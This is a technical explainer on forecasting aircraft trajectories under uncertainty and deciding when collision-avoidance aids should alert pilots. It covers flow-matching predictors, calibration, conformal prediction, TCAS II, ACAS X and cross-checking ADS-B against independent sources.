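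Many receivers do better than the minimum. With a NACp of 10 (under 10 m) and a NACv of 2 (under 3 m/s), the same sum gives 131 m after 30 seconds. From about seven seconds on, the turn contributes more error than this sum does. Better position data therefore hardly reduces the total uncertainty in forecasts of half a minute or more, and the form of the forecast has to allow for what the pilot might do.

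### Points, ellipses, paths, clouds and reachable sets

Suppose the intruder is equally likely to begin a standard turn now or to fly straight on. In 30 seconds it will be either 980 m ahead and 980 m to the side, or 1,540 m straight ahead. A single-point forecast might give the average, 1,260 m ahead and 490 m to the side, which is 570 m from both places and on neither path.

A model trained to minimise squared error will produce exactly this average. If the outcomes are a and b, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the expected squared error of a forecast m is

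p(m − a)² + (1 − p)(m − b)²

which is smallest when m = pa + (1 − p)b. Petit, Torun and colleagues (2026), in *FlowATC*, give the general version of the argument and note that a larger network does not solve the problem, since it just comes closer to the average. The usual accuracy figures may not reveal it either. The average is off by 570 m every time. A forecast that commits to one of the two paths is right half the time and off by 1,130 m otherwise, so its mean error is the same and its root-mean-square error is worse, at 800 m.

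An ellipse adds a spread to the predicted point. It normally represents a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in two dimensions, and the 95% ellipse extends 2.45 standard deviations from the centre. This suits sensor error, which clusters around one position. For the turning aircraft, the fitted ellipse is about 2.8 km long. It contains both possible positions but extends 800 m beyond each, and the Gaussian makes the centre the most likely position even though the aircraft is not expected there.

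When an aircraft could make one of several manoeuvres, several weighted paths describe the possibilities better than a single path. In *AeroCast*, the forecast for each moment is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, so one curve can follow the turn and another the straight path. No curve can be narrower than the sensor noise, so the forecast's stated precision can't exceed that of its input. ASCENT uses a simpler version, with five scored candidate paths that have no width. In both designs the developer fixes the number of paths in advance, and the weights are useful only if they match how often aircraft fly each path.

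The model can also generate a cloud of samples, each a complete possible path. FlowATC does this by flow matching. It starts with random numbers, and a trained network shifts them in 20 small steps until they form a plausible continuation of the recorded track. Different starting numbers give different paths, so some samples turn and others go straight, and no step averages the two. The cloud can take any shape, but it may miss unlikely manoeuvres. If the visiting pilot's late turn has a probability of 8%, there is a 19% chance that none of 20 samples will include it. For a manoeuvre with a probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 samples will include it.

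More samples also take longer to compute. On a workstation graphics processor, the smallest FlowATC model takes 24 milliseconds to generate 20 samples and 47 to generate 50. The largest takes 157 and 376 milliseconds. Petit and colleagues estimate that one such processor could keep forecasts current for about 150 aircraft with the smallest model or 20 with the largest. Either is more than enough for a traffic circuit, provided a light aircraft can carry the processor.

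A reachable set contains every position the aircraft could physically reach, given limits on its speed and turn rate, and assigns no probabilities to them. An aircraft at 100 knots in a 45-degree bank turns at 11 degrees per second with a radius of 270 m. If it can turn this tightly in either direction at constant speed, its reachable set after 30 seconds extends 1.5 km ahead, 1.4 km to each side and 700 m behind. The set includes the visiting pilot who turns late and the pilot with a failed engine who cuts across the circuit, without any training data on either. It still depends on the assumed limits and on the starting position. A careful developer would enlarge it by the NIC radius to allow for error in the starting position.

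Reachable sets are so large that those of two aircraft half a mile apart in a circuit overlap for the whole of their flight round it, although nearly all such pairs land safely. Reachable sets are therefore better for showing that a distant aircraft cannot be a threat than for identifying which nearby aircraft is dangerous.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of cases in which the aircraft is inside the region forecast for it. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies at every level, so that half the aircraft are inside their 50% regions and 95% are inside their 95% regions. Sharpness is how small the regions are. It has to be judged together with calibration, because a region 50 km wide will contain nearly every aircraft but is too large to be useful, and a tiny region is useless if the aircraft is usually outside it.

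Petit and colleagues trained FlowATC on 12 days of traffic around San Francisco and tested it at 28 branch points, where aircraft arriving on similar headings go different ways. They compared it with a forecaster that ignored the individual aircraft and drew its predictions from what other aircraft had done at the same point. Such a forecaster reproduces the overall mix of manoeuvres but gives a pilot no information about the aircraft in view. FlowATC matched the overall mix about as closely, and its error on individual aircraft was 47% lower on a score that rewards both accuracy and a suitable spread of predictions.

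The forecast was also nearly calibrated. In 2,329 passages, its 80% intervals contained the actual outcome 81% of the time and its 95% intervals 92% of the time. The 95% intervals therefore missed eight outcomes in a hundred instead of five, and the extra misses were in the unusual cases that a traffic aid most needs to cover. The test covered only the change in heading near the branch point, so the result does not carry over to position at a given second.

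Best-of-k errors measure none of this, because they ignore every sample except the closest. Petit and colleagues took the other samples into account by fitting a smooth density to 50 sampled positions and measuring its value at the aircraft's actual final position. The value is low if the samples miss that position or spread too widely. When they enlarged the network from 1.5 to 20.7 million parameters, the average error along the path, for the best of 20 samples, fell from 391 to 307 m. However, the density at the aircraft's final position also fell, typically by a factor of eight. A developer who compared the two models only on distance error would have chosen the one with less reliable probabilities.

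### The Swiss flow matching study

Figuet, Krauth and Barry applied the same technique to airliners in cruise in *Generative Short-Term Aircraft Trajectory Prediction with Conditional Flow Matching*. They used a month of ADS-B data from Swiss airspace above about 19,500 feet. The model receives 60 seconds of track and generates positions at five-second intervals for the next 60 seconds. They trained it on a million examples, chosen so that at least 30% contained a turn. No flight appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The test examples were sampled at random, so turns were as common as in real traffic.

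After one minute, the average of the model's samples was off by a mean of about 220 m across 512 test cases, compared with 320 m for the straight line. Root-mean-square errors, which give large misses more weight, were about 500 m for the model and just under 800 m for the straight line. The gap between the two measures suggests that a minority of flights, presumably those that turned, caused much of the error. The closest sample was less than 50 m off on both measures, but this is again a best-of-k figure.

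The study also includes a calibration test, which is rare in this field. For each forecast, the researchers ranked the aircraft's actual coordinate among 256 sampled ones. If the samples are calibrated, every rank is equally likely and a histogram of the ranks is flat. If the samples are spread too widely, the actual coordinate tends to rank near the middle. The histogram for altitude was nearly flat, but both horizontal ones peaked in the middle, more so for the sideways direction, which means the horizontal samples were spread too widely on the whole. The researchers had chosen flow matching partly because they expected its uncertainties to be naturally calibrated.

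They think wide clouds may be conservative for safety but would probably cause more nuisance alerts. The histograms pool all flights, most of which probably flew nearly straight, so the clouds could look too wide overall even if those for turning aircraft were too narrow. The study gives no coverage percentages and no separate results for turns. In its one real encounter, two aircraft came closer than the rules allow, and 83% of the sampled path pairs predicted this, but a single case cannot show whether 83% was the right probability.

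FlowATC's most extreme intervals were slightly too narrow, and the Swiss model's horizontal clouds were too wide. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they give a developer no reason to assume that flow matching will be calibrated at another airfield.

### Conformal prediction

If a model's stated probabilities are wrong, a developer can correct them using a record of the model's past errors. The standard method is split conformal prediction, which works with any model, including straight-line extrapolation. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to software that locates runways in aerial images. For a traffic forecast, the method takes four steps.

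1. The developer sets aside n calibration flights that played no part in training.
2. The model makes one forecast for each flight, say 30 seconds ahead, and the developer records the distance between the predicted and actual positions.
3. The developer sorts these n errors from smallest to largest and chooses α, the acceptable share of misses.
4. The radius q of the region is the k-th smallest error, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.

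With 99 calibration flights and a target of 95%, k is (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 640 m, the aid draws a circle of radius 640 m around each new forecast.

The proof assumes that the new flight is exchangeable with the calibration flights, meaning that all 100 flights are equally likely to have come in any order. The new flight's error is then equally likely to be the smallest of the 100, the second smallest or any other. The aircraft's actual position falls within the circle if that error is among the 95 smallest, which has a probability of 95%. The proof does not require the errors to follow a bell curve or the model to be accurate, although a poor model produces a larger circle.

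Stricter targets need more calibration flights. With fewer than 19, the formula for 95% requires an error larger than any on record, so it cannot give a finite circle. A region that the aircraft leaves only once in 10,000 forecasts requires at least 9,999 separate flights.

The guarantee holds on average over both the new flight and the choice of calibration flights. With 99 calibration flights, the true coverage varies from set to set around 95%, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, which falls to 0.7 with 999 flights. The method seems to work in practice when the data suit it. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that a conformal step brought the coverage of predicted regions for road vehicles close to the 95% target.

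Much of the skill is in choosing which error to record. If the developer records the distance from a single predicted point, the region is one circle, which for the turning aircraft has to be large enough to reach both possible positions. The developer can instead record the distance to the nearest of several candidate paths, which makes the region a set of smaller circles, one around each candidate. Best-of-five errors like those that Prutsch and colleagues report for ASCENT can legitimately be used this way, as long as the aid allows for the aircraft being in any of the five circles.

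Regions that each have 95% coverage at one moment can have much lower coverage over the whole path. If an aid gives 12 regions, one every five seconds, and each fails 5% of the time, the aircraft could leave at least one of them in up to 60% of cases. The cautious solution, a union bound, divides the 5% among the 12 moments, which makes every region larger and raises the minimum number of calibration flights from 19 to 239. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) describes a less conservative method that uses some of the calibration data to decide how quickly the region should grow with time and the rest to set its overall size. In tests that included predicted altitudes, its regions were smaller and whole-path coverage was 95.3%, compared with 99.3% for the union bound.

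### When the guarantee weakens

Exchangeability fails easily in traffic data. An aid that updates every second makes dozens of forecasts during one approach, and their errors are nearly the same because they concern the same aircraft and the same turn. If 99 calibration errors come from three flights, the developer has closer to three independent observations than to 99, but the formula still returns a radius that looks precise. Developers can guard against this by taking one forecast per flight, or at least by keeping each flight within one dataset. Petit and colleagues went further and put all of an aircraft's flights into the same dataset, then counted only one forecast for each passage through a branch point.

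The guarantee also lapses when traffic changes. A radius calculated from left-hand circuits in summer is not guaranteed to hold for right-hand circuits, another airport or a new flying school with different habits. Zouzou and colleagues mention variants of the method designed to withstand such shifts, but a developer has to assume a limit on how much conditions will change, because it cannot be derived from the recorded errors.

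Even if nothing changes, a correct average can conceal a serious weakness. Suppose that 90% of aircraft fly straight during the forecast and 10% turn, and that the circle contains 99% of the former and 59% of the latter. Overall coverage is

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.59 = 0.95

In 1,000 flights, the circle misses 9 of the 900 aircraft that go straight and 41 of the 100 that turn. That is 50 misses in total, so the aid meets its 95% target exactly, but it does much worse on turns, which are the main reason for installing a learned predictor.

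More data does not remove this problem, because the guarantee never covered turning aircraft separately. *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees* (2020), which applied a conformal method to nearly 24,000 car trajectories, found that the results depended heavily on the dataset's composition and were best when every category had enough examples. For a digital model of UK airspace, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) calls for separate evidence on climbs, descents and level flight, divided again by aircraft type. Each division leaves fewer flights per group. Among 99 calibration flights with the proportions above, only about ten would turn, which is too few to calculate a separate 95% region for turning aircraft.

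Dividing the flights into turning and straight also raises a practical difficulty, because the intruder's group is unknown until it turns. One option is to group aircraft by facts known at the time of the forecast, such as their distance from the point where most traffic turns. Another is to calculate separate 95% regions for aircraft that turn and aircraft that fly straight, and to show both every time. Aircraft in each group are then inside that group's region at least 95% of the time. The pilot gets a larger total area, but the coverage no longer depends on turns being rare.

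### What a usable statement contains

An adequate statement for the aircraft in the circuit might read as follows. Thirty seconds after its last measured position, the intruder will be within 300 m of one of two points, one on the downwind leg and one straight ahead. This was true of at least 95% of the test flights that turned and at least 95% of those that did not. The last measured position is one second old. The statement applies to light aircraft within 5 km of this runway that have a NACp of at least 8, when left-hand circuits are in use.

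An aid has to show the predicted region together with its probability, and specify whether that probability applies to one moment or the whole path, and to all flights or each manoeuvre. It also has to count the forecast horizon from the time of measurement. If the last position is five seconds old, a forecast for 30 seconds from now is a 35-second forecast, and the straight-line error for an aircraft that began turning just after the measurement grows from 1,130 to 1,500 m. An aid that ignores the age of the position will draw its region too small when reception is poor.

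The conditions in the last sentence of the statement are part of the operational design domain, the range of airspace, aircraft types and data quality for which the developer designed and tested the function. Outside this domain, the 95% has no basis, and the aid should withdraw the region or fall back on a reachable set. Software can check some of the conditions directly from ADS-B messages, which include the aircraft's category and quality codes. US rules also require a signal when the crew has declared an emergency, although a pilot whose engine has just stopped may not set it. Other conditions show up in the data only after the first forecast they affect. For example, the aid can detect a change in circuit direction only when an aircraft turns the other way.

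## Deciding when an uncertain forecast warrants an alert

An aid whose uncertainty estimates are correct still needs a rule for when to alert the pilot. Alerting whenever a collision is physically possible would mean alerts all the way round the circuit, but waiting until a collision is nearly certain would leave the pilot no time to avoid it. TCAS II uses a straight-line forecast and a few fixed thresholds. ACAS X, the family of systems meant to succeed it, uses a table that engineers calculate in advance from a random model of how intruders move. The obvious rule for a learned predictor is to alert when the probability of a conflict passes some limit, but that probability is hard to estimate.

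### Time to closest approach

TCAS II divides the distance to the intruder by the closing speed to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest. An intruder 3 nautical miles away and closing at 360 knots is 30 seconds from that point. TCAS II also divides the difference in altitude by the rate at which it is shrinking to get the time until both aircraft are at the same altitude. Under the basic rule, an advisory appears only when both times are below a threshold. The table gives the thresholds from the FAA booklet, with the minimum distance and the vertical separation that a resolution advisory aims for.

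| Ownship altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Minimum distance (nautical miles) | Vertical aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 s | none | – | – |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 | 300 ft |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 | 350 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 | 600 ft |

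The minimum distance is there because the simple division fails when aircraft close slowly. If one aircraft is overtaking another at 10 knots from 0.3 nautical miles behind, the division gives 108 seconds, although a small turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS II therefore uses a modified time, usually written as

τ = (r² − D²) / (r × closing speed)

where r is the distance to the intruder and D the minimum distance. This time falls to zero at distance D, so the slow overtaker passes the test there at the latest. For the intruder at 3 nautical miles, with D at 0.55, it is 29 seconds instead of 30. A fixed limit does the same job vertically. Up to 20,000 feet, an intruder within 600 feet of the ownship's altitude passes the altitude test for a resolution advisory even if the gap is not shrinking. TCAS II also estimates how far apart the aircraft will pass horizontally, and suppresses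 resolution advisories when that distance is large.

The program chooses a direction by extending the intruder's track to the closest point of approach and comparing a climb by the ownship with a descent. It assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of g to 1,500 feet per minute. From level flight, the ownship climbs about 110 feet in the first 11 seconds after the advisory, 210 feet in 15 seconds and 590 feet in 30. If the advisory is issued at the 15-second threshold, the rest of the 300-foot aim has to come from existing vertical separation or a manoeuvre by the other aircraft.

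### What TCAS II gains and loses by ignoring intent

Suppose the ownship in the circuit had TCAS II. The two aircraft approach the downwind leg from opposite sides at 100 knots each, so they close at 200 knots. If they are just below 1,000 feet, TCAS II issues a traffic advisory 20 seconds before closest approach, when they are about 1.1 nautical miles apart. It issues the same advisory whether the intruder's pilot is a local about to turn or the visitor who will fly on. The advisory is a nuisance if the pilot is the local but correct if the pilot is the visitor. In the visitor's case, an aid whose learned predictor forecast a turn might have withheld it.

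The same problem arises when an airliner climbs to level off 1,000 feet below another. At 3,000 feet per minute, the climbing aircraft is 30 seconds from the other's altitude when it still has 500 feet to climb to its assigned level. TCAS II has no information about that level and may issue a resolution advisory. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-TCAP Validation report for new possible altitude capture laws* notes that controllers and crews often regard these advisories as unwanted, but that if the aircraft failed to level off, only a few seconds would remain before a possible collision. An aid that relied on the flight plan would use up those seconds before detecting that the aircraft had not followed it. As a compromise, TCAS II delays the level aircraft's advisory for up to five seconds, in case the other begins to level off.

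Because TCAS II ignores intent, it also cannot anticipate a turn towards the ownship. An aircraft flying parallel to the ownship at the same speed is not closing, so the calculated time is infinite. If its pilot then turns inward, the advisory cannot come before the turn has begun, and the warning may be shorter than the threshold. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, describe this as the main limitation of any method that extends current velocities. They suggest checking both an aircraft's current and planned velocities, with a rule that no aircraft may start a manoeuvre that would create a conflict. Software on a drone could apply this rule to its own plan, but the rule does not help with an intruder whose pilot has not shared a plan.

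### How ACAS X plans for a wrong forecast

ACAS X allows for more than one future path for the intruder. FlightGlobal describes ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, as a Markov decision process that uses statistics to estimate where the intruder is likely to be. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state, the action taken and chance. Here the state includes the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical rates, the time until they are horizontally close and the advisory on display. The action is to give an advisory or none, and chance covers how the intruder may accelerate in the next second.

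Engineers assign a large cost to a near collision and small costs to alerts, reversals and other disruptions. A program then calculates the lowest expected cost V(s) for every state s:

V(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Here c is the immediate cost of action a, and P is the probability that the action leads to state s′ one second later. The program starts at the moment of closest approach, where the cost is known, and works backwards one second at a time.

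A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how this differs from a fixed threshold. Let a near collision cost 1,000 and an alert cost 1. If an alert now leaves a 0.01% chance of a near collision, its expected cost is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. If the system waits five seconds, there is a 95% chance that the intruder levels off and no alert is necessary. In the remaining 5% the system has to alert late, with a probability q that the late alert fails. Waiting therefore costs

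0.05 × (1 + 1,000q)

This comes to 0.15 if q is 0.2%, so waiting is better, and 1.55 if q is 3%, so alerting now is better. The two options are equal when q is about 2.1%. The calculation allows for a wrong forecast by including how much could still be done about it later.

All this happens on the ground before the system enters service. In flight, a tracking module estimates the current state and a threat resolution module uses the table to select an advisory. EUROCAE (2023), the European body that writes avionics standards, specifies both modules. The tables are large, and researchers have compressed those for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, into neural networks.

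The quality of the result depends on the assumed motion and costs. If real intruders manoeuvre more abruptly than the model allows, the table will sometimes recommend waiting when waiting is dangerous. The model also has no information about runways or local circuits, so it would treat the local pilot and the visitor alike.

### ACAS Xa compared with TCAS II

The most detailed comparison to date is the *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) by EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation. Its main safety measure is the risk ratio, the rate of near mid-air collisions with the system divided by the rate without it. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment.

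Such events are too rare to count in recorded traffic. EUROCONTROL built a statistical model from 22,876 close encounters in over 12 million flight hours of European radar data. It then used the model to generate millions of new encounters with similar speeds, turns and climbs, but with the horizontal miss distance always below 500 feet. Running them took about three months on distributed computers. The encounters used in the whole study were equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours.

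When pilots followed their advisories, ACAS Xa provided 16 to 24% more safety benefit than the current TCAS II, depending on whether intruders transmitted ADS-B. The gain was about 47% when one of the two pilots did not follow them. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories. Just shortening or lengthening TCAS II's time thresholds could not have achieved both improvements, because shorter thresholds reduce protection as well as alerts.

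EUROCONTROL looked for measures on which ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS II, and found several. ACAS Xa issued a resolution advisory in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II. The encounters without one were very slow convergences, and the simulations showed no loss of safety from them. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS II was slightly more effective when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. In encounters with unequipped aircraft, ACAS Xa failed to give a traffic advisory at least five seconds before the resolution advisory in 104 cases, compared with 71 for TCAS II. EUROCONTROL wants training material to warn pilots that a very close encounter may pass without an advisory and that an advisory may come with little notice.

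The simulated pilots either responded exactly as the standard prescribes or did not respond at all. Simulations that randomly vary sensor errors and pilots' responses often give higher near-collision probabilities than simulations that hold them fixed, and the increase is larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. The gains may therefore be somewhat smaller in service. At least one aircraft in every encounter was under air traffic control, so the figures are weak evidence about traffic circuits at airfields without a tower.

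Approval has been slow. EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024), an opinion from the European Union's aviation regulator, proposes rule changes to allow ACAS Xa in European airspace, and FlightGlobal reports that installation will not be mandatory. The FAA has had a standard for ACAS Xa since February 2020 and stopped accepting new applications under its TCAS II standard in March 2022. But FAA slides from about May 2025 listed no approvals or applications for ACAS Xa and showed a revised standard still in review. Work continues on ACAS Xu, the drone version. Unmanned Airspace reports that FAA standards that took effect in February 2026 include a class of airborne radar designed to support it.

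### From sampled paths to a conflict probability

A learned predictor that generates many possible paths can also produce a conflict probability. The program draws one path for the intruder and one for the ownship, and checks whether the two aircraft would come too close at any moment. It repeats this with new pairs and divides the number of conflicts by the number of pairs. The 83% in the Swiss encounter is a figure of this kind.

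This works well for large probabilities and badly for small ones. With N independent pairs and a true probability p, the standard error of the estimate is

√[p(1 − p) / N]

If the probability of a conflict is 50%, estimating it from 256 pairs of generated paths gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, there is a 77% chance that none of the pairs contains a conflict. Finding none rules out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above 1.2%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of a 1-in-1,000 probability takes about 100,000 pairs. Even the smallest FlowATC model would need more than a minute to generate that many, and the encounter would be over by then.

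Combining every intruder path with every ownship path reduces the number of paths to generate, since 316 of each make almost 100,000 pairs. However, these pairs are not independent. If the intruder has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making the one dangerous manoeuvre, there is a 73% chance that none of its 316 paths includes it, in which case the conflict appears in none of the pairs. A developer can instead sample rare manoeuvres more often than they occur and give each sample a smaller weight, but has to know in advance which manoeuvres are dangerous.

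More samples bring the estimate closer to the model's probability, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the forecast is that the aircraft will pass 1,000 m apart, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 300 m. The probability that they pass within 500 feet (152 m) is then about 0.2%. If the true standard deviation is 400 m, the probability is about 1.5%, more than six times higher. An error in the spread that is hardly noticeable in the middle of the distribution can change the probability in the tail several times over. FlowATC's 95% intervals were already slightly too narrow, and a conflict probability depends on outcomes even farther into the tail.

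Drawing the two paths separately also assumes that the pilots act independently. In a circuit, they watch each other, and one often slows down because the other has turned in front.

*Bayesian Spatio-Temporal Trajectory Prediction and Conflict Alerting in Terminal Area* (2025) describes a complete system of this kind for air traffic control, based on radar data from the Guangzhou area. Its network has uncertain parameters, so it predicts a distribution of paths for each aircraft. The program samples these paths, compares the distances between aircraft with a minimum spacing, and raises an alert when the conflict probability exceeds a set limit. Average position error was 60.3% lower than with a version of the network that predicts a single path. This result supports the forecasts more than the alerts, because the average comes mostly from ordinary flights, while the alerts depend on the tails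 of the distribution.

Rahman and colleagues studied the opposite case for drones, in which the forecast is a straight line and only the measurements are uncertain. Drones may have to stay just 50 to 200 m apart, so satellite navigation errors matter much more than they do between airliners. They added random errors to positions and velocities and counted how often the program still detected a conflict within its look-ahead time. When the drones were due to breach the minimum distance exactly at the end of that time, the program detected fewer than half of the conflicts. Measurement error puts the estimated breach after the end of the look-ahead time about as often as before it, and some of the remaining estimates put the drones too far apart to conflict. A developer who needs 30 seconds of warning therefore needs a look-ahead time longer than 30 seconds.

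Detection improves as the drones approach, because the program repeats the test with new data. If three successive tests had 40, 60 and 80% chances of detecting a conflict, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 5%. Satellite navigation errors tend to persist from one second to the next, so the real benefit of repeating the test is smaller.

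In the same study, errors also made it harder to choose a manoeuvre. One method chose the smallest velocity change that would clear the other drone, and the other pushed the drones apart at their closest point. The second method prevented more breaches, especially at low relative speeds.

A developer can avoid probabilities by setting firm bounds. *Conflict Detection Using Variable Four-Dimensional Uncertainty Bounds to Control Missed Alerts* (Karr and Vivona, 2006) describes a NASA prototype's algorithm, which surrounds each predicted path with a tube. The tube can widen in turns and extend downwards just before an expected descent. The program reports a conflict if two aircraft could come too close while staying inside their tubes, so it misses no conflicts as long as both stay inside. But Karr and Vivona leave out changes of intent, in which a pilot starts a new manoeuvre after the prediction.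 These are the largest source of error in the circuit, and a tube wide enough to cover them would be almost as large as the reachable set.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose that 1 encounter in 1,000 is a real conflict, and that a detector catches 99% of real conflicts and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless encounters. In 100,000 encounters there are 100 conflicts, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 encounters. The share of alerts that are correct is

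99 / (99 + 999) = 9%

Perfect detection would increase the share of alerts that are real conflicts to only 9.1%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to about 50%. When conflicts are rare, the aid's usefulness depends mainly on how often it gives alerts for harmless traffic.

A false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per update or per encounter. An aid that tests for conflicts every second makes 60 tests in a one-minute encounter. If each test had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 45% of harmless encounters would produce at least one. Forecast errors persist from one update to the next, so the actual share would be lower, but the two rates would still not be comparable. The aid can require several positive tests in a row before it alerts, but this shortens the warning by a few seconds.

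An aid that is right in 9% of its alerts may still be worth having. It produces about ten false alarms for each correct alert, so the benefit outweighs the cost if a missed conflict is more than ten times as bad as a needless alert. More generally, if a missed conflict costs M and a false alarm costs F, an alert is justified when the conflict probability exceeds

F / (F + M)

If the harm from a missed alert (M) is 99 times the harm from a false alarm (F), an alert is warranted when the probability of a conflict exceeds 1%. Karr and Vivona consider a missed alert likely to do much more harm than a single false alarm. But F is not constant, because EUROCONTROL warns that pilots who receive many false alerts may begin to ignore correct ones.

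### Warning time, nuisance alerts and missed alerts

For a given forecast, a developer can improve warning time, nuisance alerts or missed alerts only by worsening at least one of the others. Longer warning requires forecasting farther ahead, where errors are larger. If an aircraft flying at 100 knots makes an unforeseen standard-rate turn, a straight-line forecast is off by 300 m after 15 seconds and 1,130 m after 30. TCAS II's shortest resolution advisory threshold is 15 seconds, with a minimum distance of 0.20 nautical miles (370 m). The error is smaller than that distance at 15 seconds but about three times as large at 30. To catch the same conflicts at 30 seconds, the aid has to alert for a much wider range of predicted miss distances, so it also alerts for more harmless traffic.

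A better forecast could in principle improve all three. If a learned predictor correctly anticipates turns, the aid can alert earlier to an intruder that will turn into the ownship's path and ignore one that will turn away. Ignoring traffic is riskier than alerting earlier, because it removes alerts that a straight-line system would have given, including the one for the visitor.

To show that a learned aid is an improvement, a developer would need to run it and a straight-line aid on the same encounters and compare them at equal warning times. Metron claims earlier warnings and fewer missed alerts for AirCue, but these are not enough, because any aid can achieve both by alerting more often. The developer would also need to report nuisance alerts in traffic with a realistic share of harmless encounters, from airports and periods not used in training. The most informative cases are those in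 which only the straight-line aid alerts, and someone should examine each one and count the real conflicts.

To show with 95% confidence that an aid misses fewer than 1% of conflicts, a developer must test it on 299 conflicts without a miss. At one conflict per 1,000 encounters, this takes about 300,000 encounters, far more than a quiet airfield can provide. The developer will need an encounter model like EUROCONTROL's, built from traffic at airfields without a tower, and evidence that the model's simulated pilots turn as real pilots do.

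### When an alert changes the outcome

If an aid predicts a conflict and the pilot climbs to avoid it, the aircraft pass safely and the recording looks just like that of a nuisance alert. Counting an alert as correct only if the aircraft came close would therefore penalise successful alerts, so evaluators have to estimate what would have happened without the alert. EUROCONTROL did this by removing the effect of resolution advisories from its recorded encounters, wherever the aircraft had transmitted a message about the advisory.

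At a field without a tower, most avoiding manoeuvres leave no such message. A pilot sees another aircraft and widens the turn. A model trained on these tracks may learn that aircraft on converging paths usually move apart, and predict a low probability of conflict. That prediction may be accurate for pilots who have seen each other, but it is dangerously wrong for those who have not and therefore need the alert.

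When both pilots receive an alert, their responses can cancel each other out. If each independently chose to climb or descend with equal probability, both would make the same choice half the time. TCAS II prevents this with messages between the aircraft's transponders. The unit that first declares a threat selects a direction and, once per second, sends the other unit the direction to avoid. If the first unit selects a climb, the other is limited to advisories that keep its aircraft below. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its selection. The system can also reverse a coordinated pair of advisories once if the geometry changes.

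Coordination still depends on both crews following their advisories. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, one crew followed the controller's instruction instead of its advisory. When the intruder has no TCAS II, the unit cannot coordinate with it and can only track the intruder's movements and strengthen or reverse the advisory it gives its own crew.

A traffic aid that only receives ADS-B cannot agree on a manoeuvre with another aircraft. Two such aids can still choose compatible manoeuvres if they run the same algorithm on the same data. Rahman and colleagues call this implicit coordination and say it partly explains the success of the method that pushes drones apart. It becomes unreliable when the predicted miss distance is close to zero, because a small difference between the two aircraft's data can then change which way each should go. Implicit coordination is lost if the aids come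 from different makers or only one aircraft has one.

Leaving out the instruction does not fully solve the problem. The FAA has found crews manoeuvring based only on the TCAS II traffic display, without having seen the other aircraft, and says this can significantly reduce safety. Its guidance tells pilots not to depart from a clearance because of a traffic advisory, but pilots in the circuit have no clearance to follow. If two pilots each slow down to let the other go first, they may still reach the downwind leg together unless they agree on the order by radio.

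## Checking a forecast against independent sources

If the position in an intruder's ADS-B message is wrong, improving the model or the alerting rule will not correct the forecast. The aid can find the error only by comparing the position with another source, and the comparison is useless if that source contains the same error.

### Independent for which fault?

Two sources are independent for a given fault if that fault cannot make both wrong. The definition names a fault because few pairs of sources are independent for every fault. The table applies this definition to four sources that a pilot might compare with an ADS-B display.

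| Compared with ADS-B | Faults that can make both wrong | Faults the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet app fed by ADS-B | Wrong satellite position in the intruder | Failure of one display |
| Transponder interrogation | Wrong pressure altitude | Wrong satellite position in either aircraft |
| Camera on the ownship | Fault in a computer that merges the two | Wrong direction to the intruder, or an aircraft that transmits nothing |
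| Ground radar relayed to the cockpit | Wrong satellite position in the ownship, wrong pressure altitude | Wrong satellite position in the intruder |

If an intruder transmits a position 2 km from its true one, a pilot's panel display and tablet will both show it in the same wrong place. The pilot may still feel that each confirms the other.

Interrogation measures distance by timing a radio signal, so an error in satellite navigation cannot affect it. For altitude, however, the transponder replies with the pressure altitude from the intruder's own instruments, which ADS-B normally transmits too. A draft of the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* warns that a wrong pressure altitude spreads to other aircraft's collision avoidance systems and to air traffic control. If the figure is 500 feet too high, the ADS-B display, TCAS II and the controller will all have the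 same wrong altitude.

A camera depends on light, so it has weaknesses, such as cloud and glare, that do not affect radio. It measures direction well but distance poorly, because a small aircraft nearby looks much like a large one farther away. According to SourceHere's *Ailumina Vista™*, a vendor's listing for a helicopter aid, the aid's neural network detects traffic that transmits nothing, and one display combines these detections with those from TCAS. Merging reduces clutter, but a fault in the merging software can corrupt the data from both sources. If the software draws a single symbol, the pilot can't tell whether the sources disagreed.

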